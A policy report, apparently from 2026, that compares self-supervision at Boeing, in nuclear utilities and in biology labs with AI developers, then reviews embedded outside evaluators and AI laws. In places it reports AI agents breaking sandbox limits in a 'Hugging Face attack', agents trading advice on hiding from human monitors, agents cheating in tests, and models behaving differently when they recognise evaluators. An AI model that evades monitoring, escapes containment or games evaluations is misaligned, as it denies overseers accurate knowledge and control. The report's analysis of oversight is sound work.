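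Insiders usually know more as well. Hatheway, who wants independent testing, acknowledges that most of the researchers able to evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies building them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Many of these people speak up. In July, employees of several AI companies published a letter warning that AI might develop faster than people can understand or control it, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Wang said the letter had 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of the staff at the leading companies.

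This strongly supports letting insiders stop the work, but it gives less support for leaving everything to them, because the people at OpenAI who knew about a problem often lacked the power to act on it. The two employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring could only tell their executives. The on-call staff who looked at the test in June could have recommended stopping it, but they did not understand what they were seeing.

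Speed also matters much less for a restart. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), METR and Redwood had six days of access to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they produced a useful report. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so a similar review could have been done before training resumed.

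## How well has self-supervision worked in aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories?

AI developers have been deciding when to stop their own work for only a few years. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and biologists have supervised much of their own dangerous work for far longer. Nuclear power has the most encouraging record of the three, and its operators also face the most pressure from outside their companies.

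### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the US, approves the design of each new airliner and certifies that every finished aircraft is safe to fly. It lets manufacturers do much of this work themselves. Since 2009, Boeing has had a formal unit of employees who approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. By 2024, more than 1,000 people did this work.

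When a manufacturer's employees check its aircraft on behalf of the FAA, the checks are done by people who know the aircraft well, and FAA inspectors can spend their time on other risks. But these employees answer to both the FAA and the manufacturer, and only the manufacturer decides their pay.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how badly self-supervision can go wrong. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a similar failure caused an Ethiopian Airlines flight to crash, killing 157.

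Some of the Boeing employees representing the FAA had known about the danger for years. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

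In 2013, one representative agreed to a plan not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared this would lead to more scrutiny and more pilot training. In 2016, another asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, the problems that later brought down both aircraft. Colleagues didn't deal with the concern properly, and the representative didn't take it to the FAA. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned their executives about poor monitoring were in a similar position, but had no regulator they could report to.

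Boeing surveyed its FAA representatives in 2016. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not make up for the weaknesses in Boeing's self-supervision. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

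Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is angry in places. But the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, reached some of the same conclusions in a drier style. It found that Boeing's arrangement did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The rules did not require Boeing to share the test pilot's result, for example, even though it pointed to a lethal flaw.

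This doesn't show that delegation always fails. The inspector general also noted the FAA's historically excellent safety record. Boeing's crashes had other causes too, including competition with Airbus and bad assumptions about how pilots would react, though reviewers working under delegation were supposed to catch such assumptions.

### Were Boeing's representatives more independent by 2024?

After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of how Boeing manages safety. The panel, which included members from NASA, the FAA and several unions, interviewed more than 250 people. Its final report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024.

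Boeing had separated the management of the FAA's representatives from the design engineers in 2021 and given the representatives a neutral ombudsperson in 2022. The panel concluded that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation but still allowed them, especially through salaries and the rankings that decide who loses work first in a furlough. Some representatives said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it.

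After Boeing's reorganisation, several engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who controlled each engineer's pay and career took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. When the panel asked Boeing for data on whether its reforms were working, the company didn't provide any.

The panel also calculated that product safety made up about 4% of the annual incentive award in 2022, so an executive could do very badly on safety with little effect on that year's bonus.

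FAA staff described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing without consulting Boeing's representatives or the FAA team overseeing them, and overruled both. A Boeing engineer who takes a risk by saying no will be less willing to do so again if the FAA then overrules them. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

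### How Boeing got some of its powers back

The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022 because of production problems. In January 2024, a door-sized panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) says that the FAA then capped production of the 737 MAX. (The article also dates the loss of certification powers to this accident, but the FAA's own dates are earlier.)

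From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). This was a clever way to test self-supervision, because both were checking similar aircraft from the same factories. The FAA (2026) reported that their findings on production quality over eight months were comparable. It has therefore let Boeing issue certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft since 20 July 2026, while continuing its own inspections and audits. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

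The trial has two limitations. Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, so its staff had a strong reason to be careful. The trial also tested whether Boeing could check finished aircraft, but MCAS was a design flaw that even a perfectly built aircraft would have had.

The FAA now seems to check more of the design work itself. When it approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas. The MAX 10, which the FAA approved on 20 October, was the first airliner to go through the full requirements of the 2020 reform law, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). These requirements include stricter documentation of safety assessments. It will take years of flying to show how well the new process works.

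A version of the alternating-weeks trial could work in AI. A developer and an outside evaluator could each assess the same training runs and compare their findings. The trial would work best for frequent decisions, such as whether an alert is serious, because a company releases too few major models for a useful comparison.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. US nuclear utilities responded that year by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

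INPO's main tool is the peer review, in which its teams visit plants and look for weaknesses. In 2011, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. Between visits it monitors each plant's data, such as monthly power output and the number of unplanned events. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, says staff can compare the reactors at one site with each other and with the rest of the industry. If INPO finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement".

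INPO's reviews partly solve the problem of finding supervisors who are both knowledgeable and independent. The reviewers know how to run a reactor and don't work for the manager whose reactor they are criticising. But the industry still controls INPO, whose board consists entirely of nuclear utility executives.

INPO can't fine anyone, so it puts pressure on people with the power to fix problems. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, chief executives receive the results of their plants' reviews in person and must attend a meeting with their peers to discuss the evaluations. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with dozens of power plants, said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units but was less sure about some of the coal units. In its first 15 years,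 INPO also persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had fixed specific safety problems.

Plants also face financial pressure. INPO gives each plant a score, and the industry's collective insurer considers that score when setting premiums. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the government regulator, argues that US liability law had made the plants "the effective insurers of each other". He also claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he's right, a plant can hardly operate without joining INPO, even though membership is formally voluntary.

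Reviews are private, which probably makes plant staff more candid and reviewers more blunt. Privacy also prevents the public from checking whether the criticism is as harsh as people say.

### How much of the improvement is due to INPO?

Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the US hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO was created. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about any single cause because serious accidents were already rare.

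Unplanned shutdowns are a more useful measure because they happen often enough to count. Camacho describes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. But INPO's effect is hard to separate from other changes after Three Mile Island, including what frightened utilities would have done anyway, because every utility joined and left no non-members for comparison.

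Place estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A utility therefore saves money by preventing the small failures that might lead to large ones. An AI developer doesn't necessarily lose anything when its agent briefly reaches a forbidden website, and may even get a better test score.

INPO has also always worked alongside a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose rules plants must follow. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and a former NRC official said that the commission relies on INPO for some of the oversight of training. The two organisations have long been close, and in 1990 two members of Congress asked the government's auditors to examine the relationship. The resulting review (GAO, 1991) repeats the members' view that INPO's evaluations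 could supplement the NRC's work if the NRC used them properly.

People who wanted to copy INPO also wanted a regulator. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which the president set up after the 2010 spill, considered a similar body for the oil industry. Its co-chair said such a body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). In its chapter *Safety is not proprietary*, the commission argued that government oversight and reform within the industry had to go together.

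That balance may now be changing in nuclear power. The NRC is cutting back its oversight at the direction of the White House. Nieh has justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, which gives him a reason to praise INPO. Regulatory oversight is one reason self-supervision has worked, so reducing it may make self-supervision less effective.

Another test of self-supervision is whether newcomers join. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though others said they might. An adviser to one company, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit and that there were questions about applying INPO's model to smaller reactors. This is a reasonable point, since INPO was built around large conventional plants. But most of these companies have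 never built a reactor, so they have the most to learn.

### Biological laboratories and infections nobody reports

Besides biosafety levels and federal inspections, biologists rely on a committee at their own institution to review proposed work with hazardous organisms. Its members know the people and the building, but they may be colleagues of the scientist whose work they review. The July 2026 life-sciences policy tries to address this problem by barring conflicts of interest.

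Self-supervision is harder to judge in biological laboratories than in aviation or nuclear power, because a laboratory infection is easier to miss than an airliner crash or a reactor shutdown. A technician who catches an infection at work may think it came from a child's school, recover at home and never mention it. If the technician does suspect the laboratory, reporting it could embarrass a supervisor or stop an experiment.

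Where biological laboratories report incidents voluntarily, the number of known infections and escapes is only a minimum. A laboratory that reports five incidents may be more dangerous than one that reports none, or it may be more honest in its reporting. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people work with each organism and for how long. AI supervisors can therefore learn more from how laboratories contain organisms and have that containment inspected than from their safety record.

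AI has the same reporting problem, especially in universities, which have disclosed no cases of agents breaking their limits.

### Could AI developers copy what worked?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives nuclear plants outside inspection by people who understand the work. The closest equivalent in AI would be engineers from Anthropic and Google inspecting OpenAI's test environments, and OpenAI's engineers inspecting theirs. They would have the expertise, but they would also see their rivals' secrets. OpenAI fired three researchers over what it called mishandling of sensitive information, so it would be unlikely to welcome a competitor's staff into its training systems. A shared body with its own inspectors and strict confidentiality rules might be more acceptable. It could begin with containment and monitoring, which inspectors can check without learning much about a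 model's design.

Shared liability would be harder to copy. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says that utilities gave INPO power over themselves partly because they recognised that one company's actions affect all of them. AI developers have some of this shared interest, since a disaster at one could lead to strict rules for all of them. But a developer can also benefit when a rival has to stop work, as OpenAI did in September. None of the arrangements described so far would make Anthropic pay if OpenAI's agents broke into a hospital. An insurance pool that charged every member more after a serious breach would give each member a reason to want the others' sandboxes to be secure.

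Boeing's record is a good argument for mandatory reporting. Its representatives had the facts but could keep them inside the company, sometimes without breaking any rule. AI companies have had similar freedom. OpenAI took months to report the Medicare incident, while Anthropic contacted its victims within days. A fixed deadline would make the speed of reporting depend less on the company involved.

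Measurable standards may be the easiest condition to meet, at least in part. An unplanned shutdown means much the same thing at every reactor, but the incidents that Anthropic and AISI counted in their tests don't have such a consistent meaning. Developers could agree on a few common measures, such as how often agents make unapproved outside connections and how many minutes pass before a person responds. These measures wouldn't show whether a model was safe. Companies that detected more breaches would also seem worse, which would give them a reason to look less hard, so inspectors would need access to the logs.

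A body like INPO would probably help universities least, because it works through chief executives and insurers, and a doctoral student with a downloaded model answers to neither. The biosafety system suits universities better because it starts with the institution where the work happens. A university could require a local committee to approve how any agent trained to attack computers is isolated, and a funder could send someone to check the isolation.

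## What do outside evaluators and laws add?

Outside evaluators, who don't work for the developer, test its systems or examine its safety practices. Until recently, they mostly tested finished models. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let some evaluators work inside the company while models were still in development, roughly as INPO's reviewers do at nuclear plants. But both companies decide whom to admit and can stop inviting anyone whose report they dislike. A law can remove that choice, though the main AI laws so far target the largest developers and barely affect universities.

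### How deeply can an outsider look?

The simplest way for a company that has built the flaw-finding agent to get an outside opinion is to let an evaluator test the finished agent shortly before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some tests measure what a system can do, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. An outsider may think of tests that the developer's staff didn't.

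However, the results may be only a limited guide to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much about a model beyond the specific settings of a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for hidden misbehaviour, also warns that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

In August, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who they thought they were talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the user worked at an AI lab. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, so an evaluator is less likely to notice when a model has recognised them.

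Testing the finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Most of the trouble in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no pre-release test would have included it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different model, trained for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to build new tests.

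For a more thorough review, an evaluator can read the company's own risk report or safety case, including the confidential parts, and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The evaluator might ask, for example, which version of the flaw-finding agent took the escape tests. Apollo Research points out that a reviewer can read sensitive material and publish only a conclusion, which makes a company's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. But the reviewer depends on what the company's staff thought worth writing down. If OpenAI had written a risk report in June, it might well have left out the messages between its agents, because the people in charge had not understood what the messages meant.

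Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with continuing access close to an employee's. They can examine training runs and logs, and ask an engineer why an alert didn't lead to a shutdown. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers will always know more about their own training runs, but argues that outsiders can specialise in detecting models that scheme against their developers and apply what they learn at several companies. They can do this only if many companies give them access.

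### Two visits to OpenAI

Outside researchers got a first look inside OpenAI in summer 2026, when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. The investigation was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of the agents' records only on the last visit. Under the original plan, they would have written their report without those records.

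METR and Redwood, the nonprofits that investigated the year's most closely watched AI incident, say OpenAI's feedback affected their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI also removed some non-public information, but the nonprofits say the report lost nothing else important to their conclusions. More worryingly, they acknowledge that in making some judgement calls, they considered how to avoid deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

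The other visit was a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had to keep their laptops in the building, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. The new weaknesses they found, mentioned earlier, are good evidence that outsiders add something.

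OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses, while the public got a broad summary more than two months after the review ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to reveal any redacted material independently. A delay makes sense while a company is repairing its defences, but readers could not tell how much the summary left out.

### What the companies promised in September

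On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, partly so that they could confirm any agreed slowdown in AI development. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

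Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for how those assessors should work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include giving the developer time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the one-page document did not specify how.

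The companies then negotiated the details in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI replied that it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other.

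### What was in place by early December

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic has also given METR access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

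| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Saved versions of the model, records of the run and monitoring records | Terms not in OpenAI's summary |
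| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | A report, but no results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Six people with employee-level access | An assessment came out in November |
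| Faculty at Anthropic | Safety practices | Still under discussion in October | Still under discussion in October |

OpenAI's pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. It also reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. This restriction is serious because what a worried engineer wants to say privately could be the most useful thing an evaluator hears.

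The evaluators' subjects are also narrow. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator with that task could have asked whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed Astra and what it recommended. METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour than the one OpenAI agreed to.

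Under Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI, evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. If they learn something informally, they can ask OpenAI to confirm it formally, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so publicly. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

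Transluce also has some useful protections. OpenAI's board committee on safety and security will get the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. This partly solves the problem, discussed earlier, that company directors learn about dangers mainly from the executives they oversee. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about internal-only models, the kind that caused most of the trouble in July.

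### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Banks used to pay credit-rating agencies to grade packages of loans before selling them. If an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. Many of the top grades turned out to be badly wrong in the 2008 financial crisis. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects the same problem in a proposed market where AI developers choose among government-licensed auditors. He doubts that experience will fix it, because the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and were too small to threaten the agencies.

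Regulators could assign auditors at random, as some people proposed for the rating agencies. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve AI auditors. Random assignment still seems worthwhile, because auditors who compete for a developer's business may compete mainly by being quick and agreeable.

Some evaluators avoid taking the developer's money. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. But it pays for Faculty's work, and Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant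 business with the companies they assess, a standard by which Anthropic's first choice was a poor one.

An evaluator who refuses payment still has something to lose if their reputation and research depend on access to the newest models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. METR and Redwood's account of how they wrote the Hugging Face report suggests that she is right.

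Evaluators who spend months in a company may also start to identify with it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors get a desk, go for Friday drinks with the staff and find it harder to criticise people who have almost become friends. But Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and says a million documents are as useless to them as none. Rotating the evaluators every few months might keep this access and limit the friendships, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

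Even a fully independent team may be too small. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and that keeping up with its documents would take most of their time. If each message takes 30 seconds to read, as assumed earlier, six people would need about two and a half weeks to read what the Hugging Face agents wrote to each other. In practice, the investigators left much of this reading to AI agents. Krell doesn't reject the arrangement, but he wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

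Suitable evaluators are scarce, and money is part of the reason. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluation needs "a viable business model". A levy on developers could pay for evaluators without letting each developer choose its own, but only a government could impose the levy on unwilling companies.

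Evaluators can make mistakes too. The breaches at Irregular happened in an outside tester's own environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every test should leave a record of the exact configuration, so that a tester who discovers a fault months later can identify the customers it affected. Anthropic had to search its old runs to find this out for itself.

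### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to define independence in a 19-page standard called AEF-1. Under the standard, a company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator assessing it. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and fill in a checklist covering, for example, whether any of its staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

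Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, calls the standard full of loopholes. The employment question covers only people who work for both organisations at the same time, so it misses an evaluator who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about past ties as well. PNAS, for instance, asks about the previous 48 months.

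Some of Bak-Coleman's examples are real cases. One of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention his previous job. Neither case shows that anyone softened a finding. METR seems to have disclosed the job talks itself, since Bak-Coleman's evidence for them is a link to the disclosures in METR's assessment.

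AEF-1 also permits a competitor to control an evaluator, as long as the evaluator discloses any stake the competitor holds. Bak-Coleman mentions Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. He acknowledges that nothing public suggests Anthropic controls Goodfire. His criticism of the rule is fair, because an evaluator controlled by a rival might be too harsh as easily as too lenient.

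Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The forum could add questions about the last four years and about job offers. It would have to be careful about excluding people, since many of those who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Bak-Coleman describes a rule from two American heart associations that might suit AI. Panel members with a relevant commercial tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could help METR understand OpenAI's systems and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

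Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence an evaluator. He is right, but no disclosure form could do that. Developers will have this power as long as evaluators need their invitation, and even evaluators who fill in the form honestly will have a reason to soften their criticism.

### What the laws require

The table compares three laws with the White House accord. The EU column covers the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", not its list of high-risk uses. It also includes the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply.

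| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Presumed for models trained with over 10^25 operations | Models over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California | Six companies that signed |
| Internal governance | Assess and reduce systemic risks; the code adds a written safety framework | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same as California | Pledge to monitor models' abilities and behaviour |
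| Outside audit | Not in the Act; the code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions | Not required, but companies must describe how they use outsiders | Not required | Pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | No legal duty |
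| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches | Protects staff who work on the most serious risks; large companies need an anonymous channel | No special protection | No legal duty |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | September 2026 |

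California's law partly limits companies' freedom to ignore or rewrite their own safety rules. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. The developer can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine would hardly matter to OpenAI or Anthropic, though a public finding that one of them broke its own safety rules might.

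The outside audit is the weakest part of all four. The accord has a clear pledge but nobody to enforce it, and the California and New York laws can be enforced but don't require an audit. The EU comes closest, through a code that companies can decline to sign. (They must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.)

### Do the laws reach models that nobody has released?

California's SB 53 covers companies' internal use of AI models. A company's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The office therefore gets regular information about internal use, but only through the company's own summary.

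The EU's position is less clear because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A research model that a company never plans to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, might therefore fall outside these duties, even if it is more dangerous than anything the company sells.

California's duty to report incidents also has a high bar. The law counts four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it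 happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the 2026 incidents, so the duty to report them probably depended on that last category. The agents on the German wiki exchanged advice on hiding from human monitors, which sounds like deception. OpenAI could reply that agents cheating in tests didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either side, so a company that would rather not report could plausibly claim it doesn't have to. A simpler rule would require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computer.

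### Universities and the size limits

A university group that trains the flaw-finding agent from a downloaded model is almost certainly below all these limits. California counts a group as a frontier developer only if the group itself uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so the computing that went into the original model doesn't make the university one. Under European Commission guidelines, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. RL on a narrow task would take far less. Epoch AI estimates that even Kimi K2.5 took fewer than 10^25 operations to train.

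The EU AI Act exempts much research, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 exempted academic research at accredited colleges and universities. University labs hardly need an exemption from California's law because they fall so far below its limits.

This made sense when only a very large company could build a dangerous model. Reporting rules designed for OpenAI would be a heavy burden for a lab of four people, and most labs would never have anything to report. But the limits are based on computing power, which is a poor guide to danger, as discussed earlier. If the lab's agent broke into a hospital's computers, ordinary laws on computer crime and negligence might apply, but none of these AI laws would have required the lab to plan for the danger or report an earlier near miss to the authorities.

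California's new protections also wouldn't help a doctoral student who wanted to report that near miss, because they cover only employees of frontier developers. The student would have to rely on general employment law and the university's own rules. Outside evaluators are also unlikely to visit the university, because METR and Apollo have too few people for the companies that have already invited them.
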